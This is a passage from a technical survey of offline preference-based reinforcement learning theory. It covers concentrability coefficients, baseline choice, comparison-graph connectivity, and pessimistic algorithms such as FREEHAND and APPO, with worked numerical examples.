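$C_{\text{lin}}$ is a relative condition number for differences. For each direction $v$ in feature space, it divides the distance between comparator and baseline by the typical distance between the two responses in a pair. If a candidate has parameters $\theta$ and the true parameters are $\theta^\star$, the numerator of $C_r$ is $u^\top(\theta^\star - \theta)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $C_{\text{lin}}$ times $\sqrt{(\theta^\star - \theta)^\top \Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} (\theta^\star - \theta)}$, where the square root is the candidate's error on the sampled pairs. A version of $C_r$ whose denominator averages over the sampled pairs therefore never exceeds $C_{\text{lin}}$, and Zhan and colleagues recover the earlier linear guarantee up to logarithmic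 factors.

Suppose again that the reward is an unknown number times the length of the response, and that A has length 1 and B has length 2. Add a third response of length 3 that never appears in the data, so its density ratio is infinite. The data's average length is 1.1 and $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ is about 0.18, so $C_{\text{lin}}$ for the policy that always gives the third response is $(3 - 1.1)/\sqrt{0.18} \approx 4.5$. Comparisons of A with B are enough to find the unknown number, provided the reward is proportional to length.

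The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ does not depend on the labels, so an analyst can compute $C_{\text{lin}}$ before collecting any preference labels, for any policy whose responses can be sampled.

### Choosing the baseline distribution

A badly chosen baseline can make the coefficient infinite even when the data are adequate. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature is the same for both, so comparisons cannot determine its weight, but choosing between the responses does not require it. The only feature difference in the data is $(0,1)$. Without a baseline, the coefficient for the first response is infinite, because it involves the whole vector $(1,1)$ and the data have no variation along the first feature. Subtracting the features of the second response leaves $(0,1)$, and the coefficient is at most 1.

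At the other extreme, the coefficient is zero when the comparator equals the baseline. The numerator then compares a distribution with itself, and every reward function correctly gives an average difference of zero. The bound that goes with $C_r$ therefore guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline, with no statistical error. A learner that knows the baseline can achieve this by imitating it.

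Zhan and colleagues recommend setting the baseline to $\mu_1$ or $\mu_0$ because the learned policy is then never worse than the policy that generated that half of the data. If the learner does not know $\mu_1$, it can average over the sampled responses, which adds an error of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian suggest the distribution of the preferred responses, arguing that this makes the coefficient small. That should help most when the comparator is a good policy, because the winners of comparisons resemble a good policy more than the losers do. In the A and B example, if B beats A 73% of the time, about 14% of the winners are B. Moving the baseline from all responses to the winners lowers $C_r^2$ for the policy that always gives B from 4.5 to about 4.1. The gain is small because most of the pairs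 compare A with itself.

### Two groups that nobody compares

The bound by density ratios assumed independent draws, and it can fail completely without them. Suppose a prompt has four responses, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each making up 25% of the responses in the data. Half of the comparisons are between $a$ and $b$, and the other half are between $c$ and $d$. No policy has a density ratio above 4, so coverage is good for every policy by the standards of the previous section.

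Adding 10 to the rewards of both $c$ and $d$ changes neither the gap between $a$ and $b$ nor the gap between $c$ and $d$, so every recorded choice is exactly as probable as before. The same holds for adding or subtracting 1,000. The data can show that $c$ is better than $d$ and $b$ better than $a$, but even a million more comparisons of the same kind would not show whether $c$ is better than $b$.

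In this example, $C_r$ is infinite if the comparator always gives $c$ and the baseline is the data's mix of responses. Suppose the candidate reward is too low by $k$ on both $c$ and $d$. It then undervalues the comparator by $k$ and the baseline by $k/2$, so the numerator is $k/2$, while the denominator is zero.

Zhu and colleagues describe the same condition in terms of a graph. If each response has its own separate reward, $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the Laplacian matrix of the graph in which the responses are points and the comparisons are lines between them. This matrix always has one zero eigenvalue, which is harmless because it corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward. Their guarantee holds when the graph is connected. Each additional disconnected group of responses adds another zero eigenvalue, which can matter.

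Adding a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity makes the matrix invertible, and Zhu and colleagues allow for this in general, but it does not help in this example. The coefficient becomes finite but grows like $1/\sqrt\lambda$ as $\lambda$ shrinks. At the value of $\lambda$ they recommend, the bound stays on the order of the largest reward parameters allowed, however large the dataset.

The same argument gives the exact condition for $C_r$ to be finite when the class contains every reward function. Adding a constant to the rewards of one linked group of responses changes the comparator's value by that constant times the probability that the comparator answers from the group, and likewise for the baseline. The two changes cancel only if the probabilities are equal. With finitely many prompts and responses, $C_r$ is finite exactly when, for each prompt, the comparator and the baseline give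 every linked group the same total probability. A response that never appears in any comparison is its own group, so if the baseline never gives it, the comparator must not give it either.

The baseline determines which of the four responses have finite coefficients. With the data's mix as the baseline, always giving $c$ has an infinite coefficient, while giving $b$ half the time and $c$ half the time has $C_r^2 = 0.25$. With always giving $d$ as the baseline, the coefficient for $c$ becomes finite ($C_r^2 = 2$) and those for $a$ and $b$ become infinite. A learner with that baseline can compete with $c$, and one that uses $a$ as the baseline can compete with $b$. The analyst has to choose between these two baselines, because nothing in the data favors either.

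A restricted reward class can supply the missing link. If the reward is an unknown constant times the response's length, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ have lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, then $C_{\text{lin}}$ for $c$ is only 0.5, because comparing $a$ with $b$ reveals the value of length. Learning from language-model data depends heavily on such links, because a prompt with a single recorded pair links only two responses. Anything a learner concludes about other responses to that prompt must come from features they share with responses elsewhere in the data.

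### Which ways of collecting pairs link the responses

Drawing the two responses in each pair independently avoids broken links. If two responses each have a positive chance of appearing in either position, their chance of appearing together is the product of those chances, which is also positive. In the example, half of all independently drawn pairs would contain one response from each group. Rankings also avoid broken links, because when a person ranks $K$ responses, Zhu and colleagues build the covariance from all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs among them. One ranking of the four responses therefore compares every response with every other.

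Problems arise when the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ come from an older model and $c$ and $d$ from a newer one, and that people only compare outputs of the same model. The data then contain many responses from both models but no evidence of which model is better. A few comparisons between the models make the coefficient finite again, but it can still be large. The table gives $C_r^2$ for the policy that always gives $c$, with a class that contains every reward function and a baseline that gives each of the four responses with probability $1/4$.

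| Comparisons in the data | Density ratio of always giving $c$ | $C_r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 4 | 1.1 |
| Two independent draws | 4 | 1.5 |
| $b$ with $c$ in 10%, the rest $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| $b$ with $c$ in 1% | 4.0 | 25 |
| $b$ with $c$ in 0.1% | 4.0 | 250 |
| Only $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ | 4 | ∞ |

The density ratio barely changes while the coefficient goes from about 1 to infinity. In the rows where the responses form a chain, each link contributes the square of the probability that has to cross it, divided by the link's share of the comparisons. Half of the baseline's probability lies on $a$ and $b$, so with 1% of comparisons between $b$ and $c$, that link contributes $0.5^2/0.01 = 25$. The other two links add about 0.13 each. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* makes the same point in terms of the covariance matrix, whose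 small eigenvalues can leave the guarantee weak even if every response has a positive chance of appearing.

Some coefficients do not directly describe how responses are paired. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) measures how well a dataset covers a pair of policies, using the distribution of the first responses and the distribution of the second responses. These distributions do not determine which responses were compared. In the example, they are the same whether or not $b$ was ever compared with $c$, so a coefficient that uses nothing else is reliable only if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently.

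Developers often choose pairs deliberately. In part of their experiments, Rashidinejad and Tian sampled five or ten responses to each prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and paired the highest with the lowest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) analyzes this kind of design. As the number of candidates $N$ grows, pairing the best response with an independently drawn one makes the comparison graph approach a star, in which every comparison includes the top response. Pairing the best with the worst makes the graph approach a single edge between two responses. The paper defines a connectivity degree, which measures how well the comparisons cover the reward gaps that matter under a chosen test distribution. This degree controls the worst-case error of the learned reward under that distribution. A large $N$ can lower the connectivity degree because the intermediate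 comparisons disappear.

How much this hurts depends on the comparator. If all comparisons pair $c$ with one of the other three responses, $C_r^2$ for always giving $c$ is 0.56, lower than anything in the table, because every label gives information about $c$. If $a$ is at the centre of the star instead, the coefficient for $c$ is 2.1. A star is therefore an efficient design when the scoring model has put the right response at the centre. When it hasn't, the selection step may have discarded the best response, leaving it with no links.

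### What the coefficient asks of the learned policy

If the reward class provides no links between responses, the comparator's responses must appear in the data, and chains of comparisons must connect them to the baseline's responses. The strength of these chains determines how many comparisons the guarantee needs.

The learned policy does not appear in the formula for $C_r$. If the example included a fifth response that was never compared with any other, the coefficient for always giving $c$ would stay the same, because neither the comparator nor the baseline gives that response. But the fifth response's reward would be entirely undetermined, and the coefficient of a policy that always gives it would be infinite. A greedy learner could still end up with that policy, however small $C_r$ is for the comparator.

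## How pessimism replaces all-policy coverage with single-policy coverage

The fitted reward function assigns a reward to every response, including responses that appear in no comparison. A greedy learner maximizes this estimated reward, whereas a pessimistic learner maximizes the lowest reward consistent with the comparison data. Splitting the suboptimality into two errors shows why the pessimistic learner doesn't need data on every policy.

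### The comparator error and the learned-policy error

For a reward function $r$, let

$$G_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; a \sim \pi,\; b \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big]$$

be the advantage of $\pi$ over the baseline distribution when $r$ scores the responses. Write $G^\star$ for the advantage under the true reward and $\hat G$ for the advantage under the fitted one. The baseline cancels when one policy's advantage is subtracted from another's, so

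$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{G^\star(\pi^\star) - \hat G(\pi^\star)}_{\text{comparator error}} + \big[\hat G(\pi^\star) - \hat G(\hat\pi)\big] + \underbrace{\hat G(\hat\pi) - G^\star(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learned-policy error}}.$$

A greedy learner outputs the policy with the largest $\hat G$, so the middle bracket is at most zero. The other two terms are the amount by which the fitted reward underestimates the comparator's value and the amount by which it overestimates the learned policy's value.

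The comparator does not depend on the data, so its own concentrability coefficient bounds its error. The learned policy does, because the learner chose it for its high estimate, and estimates are often high because of an error. Suppose 1,000 responses to a prompt have the same true reward, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The error on a response named in advance averages zero, but the highest of the 1,000 estimates is typically about 1.6 too high. The learner would choose that response over one with an accurate estimate and a true reward 1 higher.

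The all-policy condition arises because the policy that the learner will output is not known in advance. A bound on the learned-policy error therefore has to hold for every policy that the learner might output, and the worst-covered of these policies determines the bound.

Lee and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for greedy and pessimistic learners that give one response per prompt. Let $\gamma^2$ bound the mean squared error of the fitted reward over the data's responses, after subtracting the average error for each prompt. The greedy learner's suboptimality is at most $2\gamma\sqrt{C_{\mathcal{R}}^{\max} - 1}$, where $C_{\mathcal{R}}^{\max}$ is the average over prompts of the density ratio of each prompt's rarest response that some function in the class ranks first. The pessimistic learner maximises the estimated value minus $\gamma\sqrt{C_1^\pi - 1}$, and its suboptimality is at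 most $2\gamma\sqrt{C_1^{\pi^\star} - 1}$.

In the earlier example, response A is better and response B makes up 0.1% of the data. With $\gamma = 0.1$, if some function in the class ranks B first, the greedy bound is 6.3 and the pessimistic bound is 0.006. The theorem is stated for numerical scores, but it also applies to comparisons of independently drawn responses, because its proof uses only $\gamma$, and such comparisons also bound $\gamma$ by the variance identity in the previous section.

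### A case in which the greedy learner fails

A large upper bound does not prove that greedy learning fails, but Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which it does. The case has one prompt and four responses, and the reward is a weighted sum of three features with true weights $(-1,\, 0.1,\, 0.9)$. No response has the third feature, and its weight only makes the weights sum to zero.

The dataset contains $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. The best response, $a_4$, never appears. This does no harm, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, as do $a_3$ and $a_4$. The $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ therefore also measure how much better $a_4$ is than $a_3$.

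The trouble comes from the single comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$. The reward of $a_2$ is 1 lower, but under the Bradley-Terry model $a_2$ still has a 27% chance of winning. No other comparison gives information about the first feature's weight, so if $a_2$ wins, the likelihood increases with that weight, and only the class's bound on the length of the weight vector, which is 2 in this construction, limits the estimate. The fitted weight is then about 1.36, when the true one is −1.

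| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ | $C_{\text{lin}}$ with $a_3$ as baseline, $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 100 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The greedy learner chooses $a_1$ and loses 1.0 compared with $a_4$. The fit is still excellent by the usual measure, the average squared error in the reward gap. The squared error is about 5.6 on one pair and nearly zero on the others, which averages 0.0006 over 10,000 comparisons. More comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ lower this average further but do not change the 27% chance of failure.

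In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the greedy learner's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$, although the proof uses $n > 500$. The proof gets 0.13 by multiplying a 0.26 chance that $a_2$ wins, a 0.5 chance that the estimate of the second weight stays below 0.5, and a loss of 1. The failure persists as $n$ grows because the construction allows only one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$. If 1% of comparisons were between these two, the greedy learner would eventually succeed, because the coefficients of $a_1$ and $a_2$ would stop growing.

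Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for a greedy learner in the setting where people compare single actions. The guarantee requires data only on states that the optimal policy visits. In those states, however, one of the two compared actions must come from a distribution that covers every available action, and it must be rare for another action to be nearly as good as the best one.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood for linear rewards

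Zhu and colleagues' remedy begins with the same maximum-likelihood weights $\hat\theta$. It then considers all weights near $\hat\theta$, measuring distance with the covariance $\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}}$ of the feature differences in the data:

$$\Theta = \left\{\theta : \sqrt{(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top (\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)(\theta - \hat\theta)} \le f\right\}, \qquad f = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{n} + \lambda B^2}.$$

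Here $c$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is the largest allowed length of the weight vector, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible. The set is an ellipsoid that is narrower in directions where the compared responses differed more often. It contains the true weights with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

The learner scores each policy by its lowest advantage over the baseline for any weights in the ellipsoid. This minimum has a closed form. Let $u_\pi$ be the average features of $\pi$ minus those of the baseline. Then the score is

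$$\hat\theta^\top u_\pi \;-\; f\,\sqrt{u_\pi^\top (\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1} u_\pi},$$

the estimated advantage minus $f$ times the policy's own $C_{\text{lin}}$. The learner outputs the policy with the highest score.

In the four-response example with $a_3$ as the baseline, $a_3$ scores zero. Whenever the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the score of $a_2$ is at most its true advantage over $a_3$, which is −1, and the score of $a_1$ is at most −0.9. The learner therefore avoids both, even when the single comparison comes out the wrong way. It picks $a_3$ or $a_4$ and loses at most 0.1. The penalty on $a_4$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with enough data the learner picks $a_4$.

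In general, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{n} + \lambda B^2}\;\cdot\; \sqrt{u_{\pi^\star}^\top (\Sigma_{\mathcal{D}} + \lambda I)^{-1} u_{\pi^\star}}.$$

Only the comparator's features appear in the bound. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can do much better. If $\Lambda \ge 2$, $d > 6$ and $n$ is large enough, every method has a suboptimality of at least the order of $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some linear problem in which the comparator's coefficient is at most $\Lambda$.

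The ellipsoid requires the reward to be linear in its parameters. When Zhu and colleagues extend the fitting result to curved reward functions, the error bound gains a term that depends on the curvature and does not vanish as $n$ grows. They leave how to remove this term as an open question.

### FREEHAND

Zhan and colleagues avoid the ellipsoid by defining the confidence set directly through the likelihood, which works for any reward class. They call the algorithm FREEHAND. It has three steps:

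1. Fit $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every function in the reward class whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of that of $\hat r$. Call the resulting confidence set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$.
3. Output the policy that maximises the worst-case advantage $\underline{G}(\pi) = \min_{r \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} G_r(\pi)$.

The slack $\zeta$ is a constant times $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$. With 1,000 functions, $\delta = 0.05$ and a constant of 1, it is 9.9. The set then contains every function under which the recorded choices are at least 1/20,000 as probable as under the best-fitting one. In the four-response example, the accidental win of $a_2$ is less probable under the true weights than under the fitted ones, but this single comparison separates them by only about 1.1 in log-likelihood, so the true weights stay in the set.

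The reason that the set contains the true reward in general is short. Take any candidate $r$ and consider how many times more probable the recorded choices are under $r$ than under $r^\star$. For one comparison, the average of this ratio over the possible choices is

$$\sum_{o} P_{r^\star}(o)\,\frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^\star}(o)} = \sum_o P_r(o) = 1.$$

Because the comparisons are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole dataset also has expected value 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $|\mathcal{R}|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{R}|$. Summing over all candidates shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate's log-likelihood, including that of $\hat r$, exceeds the true reward's by more than $\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)$. Zhan and colleagues extend the argument to infinite classes by covering each class with finitely many upper and lower envelopes.

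### The proof, line by line

Suppose that $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ contains $r^\star$, and let $r_w$ be the function in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ that gives the comparator its lowest advantage.

1. The baseline's reward cancels:
$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = G^\star(\pi^\star) - G^\star(\hat\pi).$$

2. FREEHAND outputs the policy with the highest worst-case advantage, so $\underline{G}(\hat\pi) - \underline{G}(\pi^\star) \ge 0$. Adding this quantity to the right-hand side can only increase it:
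$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big[G^\star(\pi^\star) - \underline{G}(\pi^\star)\big] + \big[\underline{G}(\hat\pi) - G^\star(\hat\pi)\big].$$

3. The learned policy drops out at this step. The true reward belongs to $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, and $\underline{G}(\hat\pi)$ is the minimum over $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, so $\underline{G}(\hat\pi) \le G^\star(\hat\pi)$. The learned-policy error is zero or negative, whichever policy the learner chose and however poorly the data cover it:
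$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le G^\star(\pi^\star) - G_{r_w}(\pi^\star).$$

4. The right-hand side is now the amount by which one function in the class understates the comparator's advantage, which is the numerator of $C_r$. The definition of $C_r$ bounds it by the error on the compared pairs:
$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le C_r\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{pair}}}\big[(g^\star - g_{r_w})^2\big]}.$$

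5. Every function in $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ fits the data nearly as well as $\hat r$ does, so each satisfies the same kind of error bound as $\hat r$:
$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The set must be large enough to contain the true reward, which step 3 requires, but small enough that every member fits the data, which step 5 requires. The function $r_w$ depends on the data, but $C_r$ still covers it because $C_r$ takes the worst case over the whole class. The bound holds for all comparators at once because the same set is used for each of them.

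The same steps prove the linear theorem, with the ellipsoid as the confidence set.

### How many comparisons the guarantee needs

Solving the last inequality for $n$ shows that a suboptimality of at most $\varepsilon$ takes

$$n = \frac{c\; C_r^2\,\kappa^2 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons. The table uses 1,000 reward functions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Zhan and colleagues do not give a value for $c$, so the table sets it to 1, and the ratios between entries mean more than the entries themselves.

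| Largest reward gap | $\kappa^2$ | Comparisons for $C_r = 2$ | Comparisons for $C_r = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 102,000 | 2.6 million |
| 2 | 91 | 359,000 | 9.0 million |
| 5 | 22,600 | 90 million | 2.2 billion |

Raising $C_r$ from 2 to 10 requires 25 times as many comparisons. If both responses in each pair come from the baseline distribution, $C_r$ is at most 2 for a policy that always gives a response making up 1/9 of the data, and at most 10 if that response makes up 1/201 of the data.

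### Never worse than the baseline

Since $C_r = 0$ when the comparator is the baseline itself, the bound for that comparator is

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\mu_{\text{ref}}).$$

One can also show directly that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over the baseline is at least as good as the baseline. The baseline's own worst-case advantage is zero, so the chosen policy's is at least zero, and its true advantage is no lower than its worst case. This guarantee holds for any number of comparisons, even when the labels are nearly useless, because the learner can always choose the baseline. It assumes that the learner knows the baseline distribution and can reproduce it with a policy.

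A greedy learner has no such protection. In the four-response example, it can choose a response whose reward is 0.9 below that of $a_3$.

### Why the data must still cover the comparator

Zhan and colleagues prove that the remaining coverage requirement is unavoidable. Consider all problems in which no outcome is more than $C$ times as likely under the optimal policy as in the distribution of the first item in each pair. For a suitable distribution of the second item, which the learner may know, every method has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at least a constant times

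$$\min\left\{C - 1,\; \sqrt{\frac{C-1}{n}}\right\}.$$

For $C \ge 2$ the proof uses two outcomes. The common one makes up a share $1 - 1/C$ of the data and has reward $1/2$. The rare one makes up $1/C$ and has reward either $1/2 + x$ or $1/2 - x$, and the learner has to find out which. Comparing an outcome with itself gives no information, so only a fraction $2(1/C)(1 - 1/C)$ of the comparisons is informative. The proof sets $x$ just small enough that the learner cannot reliably tell from these comparisons which reward the rare outcome has.

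With $C = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$, about 198 comparisons are informative and $x$ is 0.055. The rare outcome wins either 51.4% or 48.6% of the time. The standard error of a win rate from 198 comparisons is about 3.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two cases, so the learner is close to guessing. A wrong guess loses 0.055. With the proof's constants, the guaranteed average loss is about 0.005 in one of the two cases.

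For $C$ between 1 and 2, the uncertain pair appears on only some of the prompts, and on the others the data contain only the comparator's choices. The bound is zero at $C = 1$, where the learner can imitate the data. In the proof, $x$ is at most 1/2, so once $C$ is about as large as $n$, the bound stays near 0.05 instead of following the formula.

When both items in a pair come from the same distribution, $C_r^2$ is at most $(C-1)/2$, so FREEHAND's upper bound on suboptimality also grows as $\sqrt{(C-1)/n}$, matching the lower bound apart from $\kappa$ and the logarithm. The lower bound places no restriction on how the rewards of the two outcomes are related. A reward class that links them can make the problem easier, as $a_4$ shows.

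### What pessimism leaves in place

Step 3 of the proof needs the true reward to be in the confidence set, which is impossible if the reward class does not contain it. The worst case over the set can then still be too optimistic. Lee and colleagues weaken this assumption for scores, requiring only that the class capture how the reward varies between responses to the same prompt. With pointwise regression on the scores, their penalty must also allow for the part of the reward that the class misses. This requires bounding the size of that part in advance, and they warn that a worst-case bound can be too loose to be useful.

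The factor $\kappa$ also remains in the error bound, and a richer reward class still loosens the bound, here by widening the confidence set. The theory doesn't give a usable value for the slack $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is too small, the set may exclude the true reward. If it is four times larger than necessary, the error bound at most doubles, since it grows with the square root of $\zeta$.

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these. If the learner in the four-response example follows the previous section's rule of thumb and uses the most common feature vector as its baseline, it picks $a_2$, which appears in every comparison and is the worst of the four responses. Only one comparison, between $a_2$ and $a_3$, links $a_2$ to the better responses. Even if $a_3$ wins it, one label cannot rule out that $a_2$ is better, so the worst-case advantages of $a_3$ and $a_4$ over $a_2$ are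 negative. The pessimistic learner then chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1. The learned policy is still guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline, but this guarantee is weak because the baseline is the worst response. Pessimism's success in this example depends on using $a_3$ as the baseline.

### Computing the worst case

FREEHAND's third step is hard to carry out. For each candidate policy, the learner must minimise over all reward functions that satisfy a likelihood constraint, and it must then search for the policy with the best worst case. With neural networks, neither search has a reliable method. If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it also needs a confidence set for them and must minimise over reward functions and transition probabilities together.

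Zhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty. The learner trains the reward function to minimise the policy's advantage minus $\beta$ times the log-likelihood, alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward function. Each step needs only sampled trajectories and one labelled comparison. But their theorem covers the constrained version, and a fixed $\beta$ need not give the same solution.

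Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the log-likelihood is the wrong penalty for this purpose when its weight stays fixed. Their algorithm, APPO, measures how far a reward function departs from the fitted one by the average difference in the reward gaps between pairs of trajectories from the data:

$$\mathcal{E}(r, \hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau' \sim \mu}\Big[\big|\,(r(\tau) - r(\tau')) - (\hat r(\tau) - \hat r(\tau'))\,\big|\Big].$$

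APPO uses the policy that generated the data as its baseline. In round $t$, it chooses the reward function $r_t$ that minimises $G_r(\pi_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r,\hat r)$. It then moves the policy towards actions with a higher value under $r_t$. After $T$ rounds, it outputs the average of the policies.

The true reward plays the same part in the proof as in FREEHAND. Since $r_t$ is the minimiser, it does at least as well as $r^\star$ on the same objective, and rearranging gives

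$$G_{r_t}(\pi_t) - G^\star(\pi_t) \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r^\star, \hat r) - \lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r_t, \hat r).$$

The bound on the learned policy's error does not require the data to cover $\pi_t$. The comparator's error when moving from $\hat r$ to $r_t$ is at most $C_{\text{TR}}\,\mathcal{E}(r_t,\hat r)$, where $C_{\text{TR}}$ is the largest density ratio between the optimal policy's trajectories and the data's. If $\lambda$ exceeds $C_{\text{TR}}$, the negative term $-\lambda\,\mathcal{E}(r_t,\hat r)$ cancels this error. The remaining terms are a multiple of $\mathcal{E}(r^\star,\hat r)$, which is small because $\hat r$ fits the comparisons, and a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

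APPO does not need to run the policy in the environment to compute $G_r(\pi_t)$. It optimises a function $f$ that estimates the total future reward after each action. Each such function implies a reward, which is the value of the current action minus the expected value of the next state. The policy's advantage over the data is then $f$ under the policy's action minus $f$ under the recorded action, averaged over the states and actions in the data. Each round consists of two ordinary neural-network training problems. Kang and Oh call this computationally efficient, but both problems are non-convex, so the claim is more about practice than a proven running time.

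Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The reward class contains the true per-step rewards, and total rewards lie between 0 and $R$.
- The transition class contains the true transition probabilities.
- The class of functions $f$ contains the value function of every policy under every reward function in the reward class.
- $C_{\text{TR}}$ is finite.

To reach a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$, with horizon $H$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, APPO needs on the order of

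$$M = \frac{C_{\text{TR}}^2\,\kappa^2 H \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{comparisons}\qquad\text{and}\qquad N = \frac{R^4 H^5 \log|\mathcal{A}|\,\log(H|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4} \quad\text{unlabelled trajectories,}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of functions $f$, and $N$ also has a smaller requirement for learning the transitions.

In terms of density ratios, APPO's number of comparisons does not match FREEHAND's, although Kang and Oh write that the two numbers match. FREEHAND's requirement grows with $C_r^2$, which is at most the trajectory density ratio when the baseline is $\mu_1$, whereas APPO's grows with the square of that ratio. If the ratio is 100, the factor is at most 100 for FREEHAND and 10,000 for APPO. Kang and Oh note that their analysis also works with a coefficient defined through reward errors, which may be smaller for a restricted reward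 class.

They acknowledge that APPO needs more unlabelled data. FREEHAND needs on the order of $C_P^2 R^2 H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the transitions that the comparator meets. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many trajectories for FREEHAND and 16 times as many for APPO. With $R = 1$, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and leaving out the logarithms, the figure is a billion trajectories for APPO and $10{,}000\,C_P^2$ for FREEHAND.

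APPO's guarantee also requires $\lambda$ to exceed $C_{\text{TR}}$, so setting $\lambda$ requires knowing an upper bound on the optimal policy's coefficient, which generally cannot be determined from the data. FREEHAND does not require this bound.

Kang and Oh tested a simplified version of APPO on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons that a program labelled using the true reward. They chose datasets on which training with random or constant rewards fails, because on other datasets offline methods can do well without a useful reward. Over eight tasks and both sample sizes, APPO had the best average rank of the five methods, 2.1. The second-best method, at 2.3, fits a per-step reward and then runs implicit Q-learning, a standard offline method that is also conservative about actions outside the data.

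APPO had a higher success rate than this competing method in eight of the 16 settings and a lower one in the other eight. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, while the other method almost never did. On a sweeping task, APPO succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 87% for the other method.

The experiments gave the adversarial term a weight of 0.03 relative to the fit, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 33. Trajectory density ratios can be far larger than that, so the theorem does not explain these results, even though the experiments used an algorithm with the same structure as the one in the theorem.

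## Regularisation as a form of pessimism: KL and chi-squared penalties

FREEHAND and APPO are pessimistic because they score each policy with an unfavourable reward function that still fits the data. Language-model developers usually fit one reward function instead and penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that training started from. If the reference model also generated the dataset, the penalty discourages the responses with the least data. This resembles pessimism, but whether it protects the learner depends on how fast the penalty grows as a response gets rarer.

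### The KL penalty and DPO

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, and equals $(C_1^\pi - 1)/2$ if the reference policy produced the data.

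Suppose that the reference policy gives some response one time in 10,000, and a new policy gives it one time in ten but otherwise behaves like the reference. The density ratio for that response is 1,000. The KL divergence is only 0.60, while the chi-squared divergence is 50 and the average concentrability coefficient is 101. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the reference even when the reference covers it very poorly.

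With a fitted reward $\hat r$ and a penalty strength $\beta$, the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ has a closed form:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,b)/\beta}.$$

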